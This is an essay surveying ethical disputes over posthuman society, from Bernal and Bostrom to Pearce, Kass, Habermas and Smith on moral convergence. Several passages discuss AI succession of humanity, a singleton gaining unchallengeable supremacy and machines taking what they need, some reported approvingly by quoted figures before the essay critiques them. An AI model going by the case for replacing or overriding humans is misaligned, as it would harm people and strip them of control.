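# Ethical disagreement about posthuman society and the prospects for a single shared path

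## What is in dispute and what a shared path would require

A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities or form go far beyond those of any human now alive. People disagree about what a good future would be once they can enhance minds, copy them, merge them or build them from scratch. The disagreement goes back at least to a 1929 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, and the parties remain far apart. Some think a great future would have to stay recognisably human in its values, and that a world run by artificial successors might contain nothing that people now care about, even if those successors reflected at length. A contributor to an online forum discussion, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, calls this the "humanity forever" view and contrasts it with the conviction that a great future must differ radically from the present, perhaps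 down to the kind of beings who live in it. Both camps want to avoid an obvious catastrophe but disagree about what should come afterwards, and nobody knows whether they, or the minds they would create, could ever accept a single path.

### Three minds and one supply of energy

Suppose three neighbours share a solar plant and a stock of raw material, and any energy one of them uses is unavailable to the others. Ruth stays biological. Daniel moves his mind onto a computer and makes a thousand copies of it. The third neighbour is an artificial mind that engineers designed from scratch, with no human past, and it values a kind of experience that Ruth and Daniel have no word for.

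The result of sharing equally depends on what is counted. If each household gets an equal share, Ruth gets a third of the supply. If each mind does, she gets about a thousandth, perhaps too little to live on. If equal benefits count equally no matter who receives them, she may get nothing, because a computer will probably support a mind with far fewer resources than a body needs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) imagines that the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that ratio of 120 to one, Daniel's thousand copies together use about as much energy as eight people, and each unit of energy Ruth gives up could sustain 120 times as much life among the copies.

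Shulman and Bostrom see the same problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply and everyone receives an equal payment, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead allocates money by how much benefit it produces, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. Voting also disadvantages Ruth, because Daniel's copies outnumber everyone else. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans who could duplicate themselves would probably change their constitutions, for instance by making Daniel's copies share a single vote. A rule that people would accept for themselves in the same position is harder to dismiss as prejudice against digital minds.

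### Who the parties are and how they differ

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) sets a stricter test for the word posthuman than the one above. A posthuman must greatly exceed what any current human could reach without new technology in at least one of three general capacities: healthspan (staying healthy and active), cognition and emotion. Ruth could pass this test without leaving her body if medicine kept her vigorous at 170. Daniel might fail it on his first day as software, with the same wits and memory as before, although his change of form meets the broader definition. Bostrom has some sympathy with people who would drop the word altogether. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles, for example, uses it for a completely different idea.

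A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether it began as a copy of a human brain or as a new design. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term only for computer systems capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be them. This matters for the three neighbours because on many moral views a machine that feels nothing has no claim to energy for its own sake, though some philosophers would grant one to an unconscious mind with goals. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with relevant expertise for forecasts. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030 and 50% that they will exist by 2050. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected AI systems built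 by machine learning to be the first with that capacity. If they are right about the order, the designed mind will arrive before Daniel uploads.

Such minds differ from present humans in several ways that matter for ethics. They can be copied, for example, and it is not obvious how many claimants copying adds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, argues that copies start to gather different experiences at once and soon differ as twins do; Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that their paper conflates two ways for digital minds to outweigh humans, by sheer numbers and by one mind's greater capacity to benefit. The objection seems fair, and the distinction matters in practice, because a cap on copying would limit the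 claims of Daniel's crowd but not those of a single mind that gains more from each unit of energy than any human can.

Yampolskiy lists as open questions whether two minds could combine into one and whether one could split into several. If Daniel's copies could merge again, a thousand claimants would become one, and someone would have to decide what happened to the promises each had made separately.

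Differences in thinking speed would distort any dealings between the neighbours. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. If Daniel thought a thousand times faster than Ruth, a year's pause in their negotiations would feel to him like a thousand years. A digital mind might also last indefinitely, or its owner might erase it as soon as a better version came out, so that vast numbers of mature minds lived very short lives.

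The range of experience may widen too. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers would not need to copy that imbalance. They could also choose what a mind wants. A digital mind might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. It might also have a built-in wish that Ruth keep her share of the power, which is a problem for any theory based on consent. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer a mind to agree, and they compare it to editing the genes of human children for the same purpose. If people can design a mind's desires, universal agreement is weaker evidence that an arrangement is good.

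### Four meanings of a single shared path

People who hope for a single shared path may mean that everyone comes to hold the same moral beliefs, comes to have the same motives, or lives under the same rules while continuing to disagree. They may also mean a single outcome that force or competition imposes on everyone. Moral convergence means that minds with different starting values come to hold roughly the same moral view. This is shared belief, and it need not lead to shared motives, rules or outcomes, though writers often assume it will.

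All three neighbours might come to believe that energy should go first to whoever is suffering most, and the designed mind might still be unmoved by that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the "amoralist", who seems to be rational and to make moral judgements yet is utterly indifferent to them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a being is possible. On the view named after David Hume, belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Opponents answer that a moral belief can move a person by itself, or can produce the desire it needs. Even if the opponents are right, shared belief does not guarantee shared effort. Forethought's essay on the long-term future, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), notes that people who suspected that a moral truth would move them against their own interests could decline to learn it.

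Shared motives can also exist without shared beliefs. All three neighbours might want to keep the last forest standing: Ruth because she thinks it sacred, Daniel's copies because they are fond of it, and the designed mind because its engineers gave it that wish, though it thinks all talk of morality is confused. They would work together without agreeing on any moral claim. But a shared motive may be too general to help. Each neighbour could sincerely want to do whatever is best, whatever that turns out to be (philosophers call this promoting the good *de dicto*), and still fight the others over the solar plant because they disagree about what is best.

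Common rules require less, because no one has to change their mind about what matters. The neighbours could agree on energy quotas even if each thinks the others are wasting theirs. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, 99.99% of resources go to the digital minds that turn them into wellbeing most efficiently, and 0.01% go to humans. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing would find this almost exactly as good as giving the digital minds everything. An ordinary human might find it more than 90% as good as humans having everything, because an economy of digital minds could be so rich that a tiny share of it would far exceed all present wealth. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder task is to stop one side from trampling the other later.

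In *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) called an arrangement that rests only on self-interest or group interest a mere modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". He preferred an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies each find reasons within their own outlook to support the same principles of justice. If Daniel keeps to his quota only because he would lose too much in a fight, the quota will last only until he has enough copies to win easily. Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, where citizens cannot rapidly copy themselves, so his worry about such arrangements applies with more force here.

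An imposed outcome requires no agreement. It could come from a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. If the designed mind gained that position, Ruth and Daniel would live by its plan whatever they believed. They might do so for a very long time if its early decisions fixed values or institutions more or less permanently, which is called lock-in. Competition can also impose an outcome, without any ruler. Suppose that some of Daniel's copies like to copy themselves and others do not. Before long, most of the population descends from those that do, wages fall towards the cost of running a computer, and Ruth can no longer earn enough to eat. A future like this, shaped by competition into something almost no one would have chosen, is called an evolutionary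 future. Forethought observes that it could arrive even if nearly everyone were motivated by the same moral view. All three neighbours might believe that copying should stop and want it to stop, but each might go on expanding for fear that the others would.

### Truth, agreement and better-informed values

Whether agreement would be worth having for its own sake depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, though some philosophers use the term more loosely for any view on which moral claims try to state facts and some succeed. In the stricter sense, agreeing that an action is right does not make it right, just as agreeing that a bomb is safe does not make it safe (Dancy 2011, *Moral realism*). If realism is correct, the three neighbours could vote unanimously to erase half of Daniel's copies and all be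 wrong. Their disagreement alone would not count against realism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that people disagree in nearly every field, including fields where nobody doubts that there are facts to find.

Moral antirealism is the view that there are no mind-independent moral truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains one version with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everyone could be mistaken about that. But it is worth $1000 only because of how people value it, and if they all valued it more, it would be worth more. On this version, moral facts depend on people as the diamond's worth does. Other antirealists think that moral judgements express feelings rather than beliefs about what is true, or that they express such beliefs but are never true. Any of these views removes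 one possible cause of convergence, since there would be no independent moral fact for Ruth, Daniel and the designed mind each to discover from their different starting points. If they came together, it would have to be because of something they already wanted or how they influenced one another.

Idealisation means working out what someone would value if they were better informed, more consistent and had more time to think. For example, Ruth might want to cut the power to Daniel's copies because she is sure they feel nothing, and then learn that they suffer during every outage. Her earlier wish was a mistake by her own standards, even though she has not adopted anyone else's morality. Some antirealists use this idea to explain how people can be wrong about values even if no values exist independently of what anyone thinks. Ruth's case is easy because it involves correcting only one false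 belief. The philosophical argument over reflection centres on whether an idealised Ruth and an idealised artificial mind would reach even roughly similar values.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed a posthuman society. The available material consists of written records of what people have hoped or feared, arguments in moral philosophy, surveys of living humans, tests of present AI models, designs for collective decision-making and for dividing resources, and mathematical models of bargaining and competition. Surveys come closest to observation, but they sample humans rather than posthumans. Yampolskiy estimates that about 100 billion humans have ever lived and considers all their minds a tiny and very homogeneous fraction of possible minds, so even unanimity among humans would be little evidence about the rest. AI models are a different kind of system, but they learn largely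 from human writing, so their agreement with people is not independent evidence that unlike minds converge.

Humans may also be unable to grasp what a radically enhanced being would care about, just as chimpanzees, in the comparison Bostrom makes in *Transhumanist Values*, cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy. This is a problem for both optimists and pessimists, since confidently predicting that posthumans will never agree requires as much knowledge of their concerns as predicting that they will.

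Models avoid some of this problem because a few of their premises hold for any mind that uses resources. For example, two minds cannot use the same unit of energy. Other premises, such as what the parties want and whether they can enforce a bargain, are guesses, and changing them can change the results. Expert forecasts also rest on guesses. Caviola and Saad call their forecasts speculative and warn that their sample probably includes too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

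## Rival aims for posthuman society, from 1929 to today

### Bernal's divided humanity

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal gave about even odds to a future in which some people would leave Earth, replace most of their bodies with machinery and become a new species. He reasoned that human societies had until then mainly been ways of cooperating to get food and comfort, and that science would eventually make both plentiful. Humanity could then settle down to enjoy itself indefinitely, or it could find a new purpose in thinking, which people had so far done mostly to survive.

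Bernal doubted that everyone would choose to alter their bodies, since when some fish left the water, more stayed behind. He thought earlier elites had never split humanity permanently because their differences were superficial and others could copy them. Scientists might do so, because once they began altering their bodies, nobody could catch up by imitation. He guessed that scientists, and the technicians and experts who thought like them, would make up about ten per cent of the world's population. Leaving everyone else unaltered would avoid the struggle of trying to change them and reduce their hostility, because people with peace, plenty and freedom might not mind what a few useful fanatics did to themselves. By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to do anything about it.

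Bernal thought two forces still held mankind together. First, science depended on everyone else for labour in its increasingly factory-like laboratories and for recruits, since nobody could tell at birth who would become a genius. Second, scientists themselves were emotionally conservative. They felt they were serving humanity even when inventing depth charges, and the idea of abandoning most of it would have shocked them. Bernal expected both forces to weaken. Scientific institutions would gain their own funds and, in some future Soviet state, gradually become the government. Schools would teach children to rank scientific values above moral and political ones, so fewer people would object.

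Bernal wrote that if the Earth had no room for both kinds of human, the altered would reduce the numbers of the unaltered until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. A gentler possibility was that the altered would settle in space and leave the Earth to the others as a "human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants did not know they were being observed. Bernal thought this should please both the scientists, who wanted knowledge, and the humanists, who wanted a good life on Earth. But the people in the zoo would not have consented to the arrangement. Later writers have proposed openly reserving the Earth for unmodified humans, who could then at least accept or refuse the offer.

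Bernal also thought that the altered humans might disagree among themselves. He expected them to link their minds closely enough to weaken the individual ego, and he asked whether the linked minds would fuse into a single intelligence or form a growing number of separate groups that would develop differently and come into conflict. The distances of space seemed to him to make conflict among many groups more likely, though he allowed for great advances in communication and rational conduct. He also expected these beings to control their own feelings. He thought most people alive in 1929 would probably have used that power to choose permanent ecstasy, but that their successors would have discovered that happiness is not an end of life.

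Bernal would have counted it as a loss if humanity stopped developing. He argued that when people get what they want, they change and want something new. If he is right, even a sincere agreement about the future may not last, because the parties may want different things once they have what they agreed on.

### The case for keeping human nature

Bostrom calls people who oppose using technology to modify human nature "bioconservatives". The best-known bioconservatives have quite different reasons and would not all object to the same things.

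The magazine Foreign Policy asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare, according to Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama that borrows his title. The political theorist Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, chose transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology, and argued that it might harm equality first. The US Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men were created equal, but it left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly came to accept that being human entitles someone to equal rights. Fukuyama thinks this rests on a belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. Enhanced people might then claim greater rights, and those who could not afford enhancement, above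 all in poor countries, would fall behind.

Fukuyama also argues that human traits are linked. In his view, people who were never violent could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, so removing a bad trait may unintentionally destroy a good one. First Things' *Fukuyama v. Fukuyama* objects that in later work he disregards the restraints on technology that he once worked hard to establish.

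The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects more narrowly to parents choosing a child's genes for reasons other than health. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species* (2003), he compares this with upbringing. If parents push their daughter to become a musician, they give her reasons that she can answer, so she can later argue with them, decide they were wrong and take up boxing. If they chose her genes for music, she has nothing to argue with because their intention is part of her body, and she may no longer feel that she is the undivided author of her own life.

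Habermas also worries about how selecting a child's traits would change her relationship with her parents. Modern law and morality, he argues, assume that no person's dependence on another is irreversible, but a designed person can never change places with her designer. He thinks democracy would not solve this problem, because a law telling parents which traits to select would invade their private lives, and a law merely permitting selection would leave each child subject to her own parents' decision. He makes an exception for healing, because a doctor can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree to avoid a serious disease.

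He admits that people might get used to being designed, as they got used to the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, and that a daughter who loves music may feel no conflict. So he treats the argument as a reason for caution rather than as proof. The argument gives little reason to stop an adult such as Daniel from altering himself, but it applies much more strongly to the designed mind in the three neighbours' dispute, whose makers chose everything about it, perhaps including whether it could object.

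Kass (2003), then chairman of the US President's Council on Bioethics, objects to changing people by means that bypass human understanding. Someone who overcomes fear by facing frightening things can see how the effort led to the result, whereas someone who takes a pill against fear is passive and does not become brave. Kass thinks the usual worries about safety, cheating and unequal access matter, but a perfectly safe drug available to everyone would still trouble him. He does not object to a method merely because it is artificial, as people have been improving their lives by artificial means since they first sewed clothes.

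Kass also doubts the goals. He imagines a world in which everyone has the body of a thirty-year-old until they die. Sons would never become stronger than their fathers, the old would have no reason to make way for the young, and the young would take longer to mature. People preoccupied with staying ageless would be less willing to have children. He thinks that seriousness, the love of beauty and the ties between generations all depend on people knowing that their time is limited. This is partly an untested prediction about what long-lived people would be like. But he also claims that a good life consists of a person's own activity, which pleasant feelings only accompany, and this claim does not depend on the prediction.

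### The freedom to choose one's form

*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) favours "wide personal choice" about enhancement. Its more than twenty authors included Bostrom, David Pearce and the philosopher Max More, who want noticeably different futures. It supports the well-being of all sentient beings, including future artificial intellects, and warns that some uses of technology could destroy most or all of what people value, but it does not settle what a good posthuman life would contain.

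The reasoning behind it is clearest in More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. More argues that human nature is one point on an evolutionary pathway, so people owe it no allegiance and may reshape it by standards they have thought about. Since they will want different things, each should decide for themselves, which More calls morphological freedom. A being's moral status depends on its sentience, intelligence and personhood, whatever its species. More neither expects nor wants a perfect society. He wants endless progress, and would count it as a loss if a ban or a finished utopia stopped it. Humanity+'s *The Transhumanist Manifesto* adds that nobody should ever be forced to augment themselves, so Ruth could stay as she is.

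Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies to the bioconservatives one by one. Against Kass he argues that nature's gifts include cancer, dementia and a capacity for genocide, so being natural cannot make something worth keeping. This is true, but Kass had already made much the same point, using smallpox and malaria. Kass claims that particular parts of human nature are good, and Bostrom would have to show that they are not, or that enhancement would preserve them. Bostrom has a stronger reply on *Brave New World*, the Aldous Huxley novel that Kass offers as a warning. Its rulers deliberately stunt people's minds and train them not to think independently, which is the opposite of enhancement. Kass would still object, however, to a brilliant and independent person who owed her courage to a pill.

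Fukuyama's argument about equality works only if rights depend on something that enhancement would take away. Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of dignity and says that posthumans could have both. One is moral status, a right to basic respect, and the other is excellence, which people already have in very different amounts. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else, so he sees no reason why they could not include posthumans too. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Bostrom, in discussing dignity as excellence, borrows from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but ignores passages in which Kolnai warns against this kind of posthuman world.

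The historical comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because in those cases the powerful had to recognise people with less power, whereas posthumans might be more powerful than humans. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, discusses Joseph Vukov's definition of a person as an individual belonging to a natural kind that normally has some advanced mental capacity. A human with severe brain damage would still qualify, and so could a sophisticated robot. But someone has to decide which capacities count as advanced. Porter points out that if posthumans were as far above humans as humans are above beetles, they might set the standard too high for any human to meet.

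Three other bioconservatives, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, fear that humans and posthumans might attack each other, and they want to treat human cloning and inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom thinks a war is unlikely because he expects a continuum of differently modified people rather than two species. He notes that the tallest 90% of the population could already enslave the shortest 10% but do not. This comparison leaves out posthumans who might be thousands of times faster than humans or able to copy themselves. Bostrom does say that anyone who creates a being capable of taking over the planet would have a duty to make sure that it had humane inclinations.

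Bostrom replies to Habermas that a child whose parents chose her genes has as much freedom as one whose genes came from chance, and perhaps more if she is healthier and more talented. That addresses her opportunities but not her relationship with her designers. His reply to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that the living would hold their descendants in bondage, is a better answer to Habermas. Bostrom argues that descendants with better technology could undo what their ancestors did. If the musical daughter can later edit her own genes, her parents' choice is no longer irreversible, and much of Habermas's argument fails. The same would be true of a designed mind, unless its makers had also made it want to stay as it was.

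Defenders of free choice have more trouble with competition. Fukuyama asks whether others will have to follow once some people move ahead. Kass gives the example of American football, where a player who refuses steroids risks serious injury if all his opponents take them. He thinks parents who refused memory drugs for their children might one day seem neglectful. A right not to be coerced would protect Ruth from the government, but not from having to compete for jobs with people who never need to sleep. Bostrom recommends education, persuasion and social reform, and would normally let the state restrict enhancement only when someone uses it to harm another person. It is unclear whether putting Ruth out of work would count as harm. Counting it would let the state restrict almost any useful enhancement, but otherwise her right to remain unmodified may give her very little protection.

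### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

David Pearce thinks that wide personal choice leaves out what matters most. In his 1995 manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, he proposed using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in all sentient life, including animals. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, but Max More names him as a possible exception to the rule that transhumanists do not seek utopia.

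Pearce told Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, that anyone in agony knows directly that it is bad. Pain is useful to an animal as a signal that something is wrong, but a different signal could do the same job. On a rough scale, human experience now runs from -10 to +10, and Pearce wants to move the whole range to between about +70 and +100. A person who touched a hot stove would then drop from, say, +95 to +72 and pull her hand away, still far happier than anyone alive today. He compares three ways of raising the scale. The first is to stimulate the brain's reward system with electrodes, but laboratory rats given this stimulation pressed a lever until they collapsed, which shows why most people find the method repulsive. Drugs might serve as a stopgap. He prefers to edit genes, beginning with a few that affect pain and mood, because people could then keep their relationships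 and interests and go on living in the real world.

Kass's essay contains a strong objection to this plan, though it does not mention Pearce. Kass argues that someone who sees a murder should feel horror, and that a person who cannot grieve has not loved. Pearce replies that people with chronic depression suffer without needing any happiness for comparison, so happy people should not need misery either. If they want contrast, they can have it between pleasure and greater pleasure. He also claims that pleasure makes life feel meaningful, since severe depression tends to take that feeling away.

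These replies address the claim that happiness requires unhappiness, but not the claim that horror is the right response to a murder. A witness at +70 would get the information and might call the police just as quickly, but she would still feel blissful. Pearce would see no loss in that, while Kass would consider her diminished as a human being.

Pearce suspects that attachment to suffering is mostly a preference for whatever already exists. As a test, he asks people to imagine an alien civilisation that has long lived in bliss, and to say whether they would urge the aliens to bring back agony. He thinks almost nobody would. That seems likely, but the test is weaker than it looks, because someone could refuse to hurt the aliens and still think their lives lacked something.

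Pearce disagrees more sharply with classical utilitarians, who at first seem to be his closest allies. They want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, whereas he is a negative utilitarian, for whom preventing suffering comes first. Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. A classical utilitarian could accept this if the city were happy enough, but Pearce could not. He says he would press a hypothetical switch that ended all suffering even though it would end all life, but in practice he wants the law to protect the sanctity of life. Some critics find pressing the switch monstrous. He replies that classical utilitarianism also has a monstrous conclusion, since it seems to require converting all matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

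In another interview, with William Joy, Pearce worried that talking about negative utilitarianism could damage the campaign, because people of many religious and secular views could support phasing out involuntary suffering. He is probably right about the early stages. Someone who wants to cure chronic pain could work with him for decades before it mattered that they disagreed about whether to keep the universe inhabited, but by then they would have built powerful tools together.

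### Whether artificial minds should succeed humans

Pearce wants humans to upgrade themselves, but others would accept a future that belonged to machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that culture had already become more important to human life than genes, and that intelligent machines could inherit and extend it. He thought of such machines as children of human minds. Like ordinary children, they would eventually become independent, and their parents would fade away. A person who loves an adopted child already accepts that an heir need not share their genes, and Moravec in effect asks why the heir's body should matter either.

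Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards, gave a different argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation represents a single human view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or AI-augmented humans would inevitably succeed present-day humanity. People could choose to see these successors as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified, and he encouraged them to take pride.

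The argument's first premise is that there is no shared path, so agreement among humans would undermine the argument. Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Death, for example, has been inevitable so far, and Pearce and More both want to end it.

Pearce objects that the machines would not be conscious. He told Raal that no classical digital computer will ever have a unified mind, because it cannot solve the binding problem, the puzzle of how separate physical processes combine into one experience. If he is right, a civilisation of machines could fill the galaxy with science and art and contain no joy. Most of the specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey would probably not accept his premise, since they thought digital minds very likely to be possible. But even if digital minds are possible, a machine that talked fluently about its feelings might have none, so it would be an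 enormous risk to hand over the world on the assumption that it did.

Other people reject succession even if the machines are conscious. Elon Musk has recounted an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. The accusation has some force, because on More's principles a being's species should not decide how much it matters. But equal moral status would not entitle machines to replace anyone, just as a newborn child has no claim to its neighbours' houses. Page could also reasonably welcome his own replacement, but he could not consent on behalf of eight billion other people. Supporters might answer that every generation takes over from the last without asking permission. That is a good answer if the remaining humans live out their lives in safety and have as many children as they like, but it fails if the machines simply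 take what they need.

### Critics of the whole project

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think the argument about which posthuman future to build is part of the problem. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism; extropianism, More's early version of transhumanism; singularitarianism, which expects runaway technological change; cosmism, which looks to life beyond Earth; rationalism, an online community devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

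Gebru and Torres argue that these movements overlap in their members and ideas and share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They say that visions of a vast and happy posthuman civilisation have helped drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task. In their view, the race harms people now, especially those who are already badly off, through exploited labour, biased systems and the concentration of power. They also argue that nobody can properly test whether such a system is safe, because nobody can specify everything it is for. They want engineers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. They see the attention and power that these visions take from living people as a loss.

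Gebru and Torres argue against transhumanists that people in an unequal society will choose "improvements" that reflect its prejudices. Unlike Kass's objection, theirs does not depend on human nature being precious. Bostrom defends transhumanism by arguing that coercive eugenics was a crime committed by governments, and that individual freedom protects people against a repetition. But Habermas had already described parental selection as "liberal eugenics", and many parents freely making the same choice could shrink a minority just as a law could.

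James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing futurism, objected to the acronym in a 2023 essay, arguing that it treats loosely connected people as a conspiracy. The primary texts partly support them. Bernal looked forward to a Soviet state run by science, More describes transhumanists as ranging from libertarians to social reformers who may favour a world government, and Pearce denies that digital computers can ever have minds. A shared history also does not make an idea false. But a movement can do harm even if its members don't agree on everything, and the case against using biased systems and exploiting workers would be just as strong if transhumanism had never existed.

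### Facts, values and the right to decide

Better knowledge would settle some of these disputes, because they rest on predictions that experience could show to be wrong. Bernal expected a sharp division between altered and unaltered people, while Bostrom expects a continuum. Fukuyama thinks jealousy and love are inseparable, while Pearce thinks a few genetic changes could remove a great deal of misery without removing what people care about. The most important question is whether machines can have experiences. If Pearce is right that digital machines cannot, no one in a future of digital successors would experience anything, and most people who now welcome such a future would presumably stop welcoming it.

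Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. Kass and Pearce could have a complete account of the brain and still disagree about whether a blissful witness to a murder had lost anything. Bernal and More want development that never ends, so they might see a permanently contented civilisation as a failure, while Pearce would see it as a success if nobody in it suffered. Pearce also disagrees with the classical utilitarians about how much joy could make up for one child's torment.

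Nearly all of them would accept curing serious disease, but it isn't always clear what counts as treating one. Kass asks whether giving growth hormone to a child who is merely short and unhappy about it is treatment. If doctors bring all the short children up to average height, the children who used to be average become the short ones and have the same claim to treatment.

The last kind of disagreement is about who may decide. Letting everyone choose for themselves would be a workable compromise if each person's choice affected only that person. But Fukuyama fears for equality and Kass for the relations between generations, and Ruth cannot preserve either by refusing enhancement on her own. That is why, according to Bostrom, bioconservatives often ask for broad bans, which would take away Daniel's choice. Individual choice is also harder to apply to children. Habermas objects that a designed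 child never agreed to the design, and Pearce could answer that no child ever agreed to be born capable of agony. Artificial successors might eliminate individual choice altogether, since a single laboratory could decide for everyone.

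## Philosophical arguments on whether reflection leads to moral agreement

Learning every fact about the brain would not by itself settle the dispute between Kass and Pearce, but they could also reason more carefully, notice where their own values conflict, and imagine in detail living in each other's preferred world. Some philosophers have argued that people who did all this would end up wanting the same things, and a few have made the same claim about every possible mind.

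### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith made one of the boldest of these claims in *The Moral Problem* (1994). People treat morality as objective, and they expect anyone who thinks an act is wrong to feel some reluctance to do it. Yet if Hume was right, only desires move people to act, and desires differ from person to person. Smith tried to reconcile these ideas by tying moral facts to the desires people would have if they were fully rational. For Smith, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines her options vividly, makes no mistakes about how to get what she wants, is not depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together coherently. He held that nobody has a genuine reason to do anything unless fully rational people would share the same desires.

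Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains why moral agreement had to include all possible agents. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident. In another possible world everyone might want something else, and the moral facts there would be different, which is the relativism he hoped to avoid.

Smith expected agreement because he thought a rational person desires what she believes is desirable, so an argument that changes her beliefs will also change her desires. He expected that as religion declined and people became better at critical thinking, moral arguments would improve and people would drop beliefs that no good argument supports. Eventually everyone would have the same moral beliefs and therefore the same desires. The link between belief and desire holds almost by definition, since Smith counts anyone who lacks it as less than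 fully rational. The claim that everyone would reach the same moral beliefs is much harder to defend.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that some people like chocolate ice cream and others vanilla, and that reasoning is unlikely to change this. Smith's answer was that a liking is part of a person's circumstances, so everyone can agree that someone who likes chocolate has a reason to choose it. Sobel accepts this but points out that people do not treat all their preferences this way. In an example he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. His dislike of spinach is a mere taste, while avoiding cruelty is an ideal. For everyone's desires to converge, people would have to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and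 then share all the same ideals, including personal ones that nobody considers a moral duty. Ruth might want to stay biological even if she would enjoy being software, while Daniel might think that having a body is a matter of taste, and they could differ in this way without either having reasoned badly or got a fact wrong.

Smith also pointed to past moral disputes that argument had settled, but Sobel replies that agreement among people with a common moral vocabulary is weak evidence about agents who start with almost nothing in common. Sobel also finds it absurd that reasons should depend on unanimity. If even one rational being had different desires, Smith's theory would imply that nobody had any reason to avoid pain. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, is also pessimistic about convergence. He concludes that if there are any reasons, Smith is probably wrong either about what they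 are or about whether they are the same for everyone.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised another objection. He imagined a successful criminal who is well informed and thinks clearly, but sees no reason to care about the harm his crimes do to others. Smith replied that such a man is intellectually arrogant because he ignores the fact that almost everyone disagrees with him. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate, because a theory that requires unanimity has a problem if even one rational person prefers to cheat.

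Smith now says he failed to show that rational agents would agree. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names parody the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's arguments, finds good grounds for rejecting their premises, and reaches a stable view. Shinger remains a utilitarian, while Shcanlon still thinks some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. Smith would need to know whose premises are credible to say which of them is the ideal reasoner. He cannot identify credible premises as those that lead to the moral truth, because he had defined the moral truth as whatever ideal reasoners agree on. Shinger and Shcanlon might eventually agree, but Smith's original argument gives no reason to expect it.

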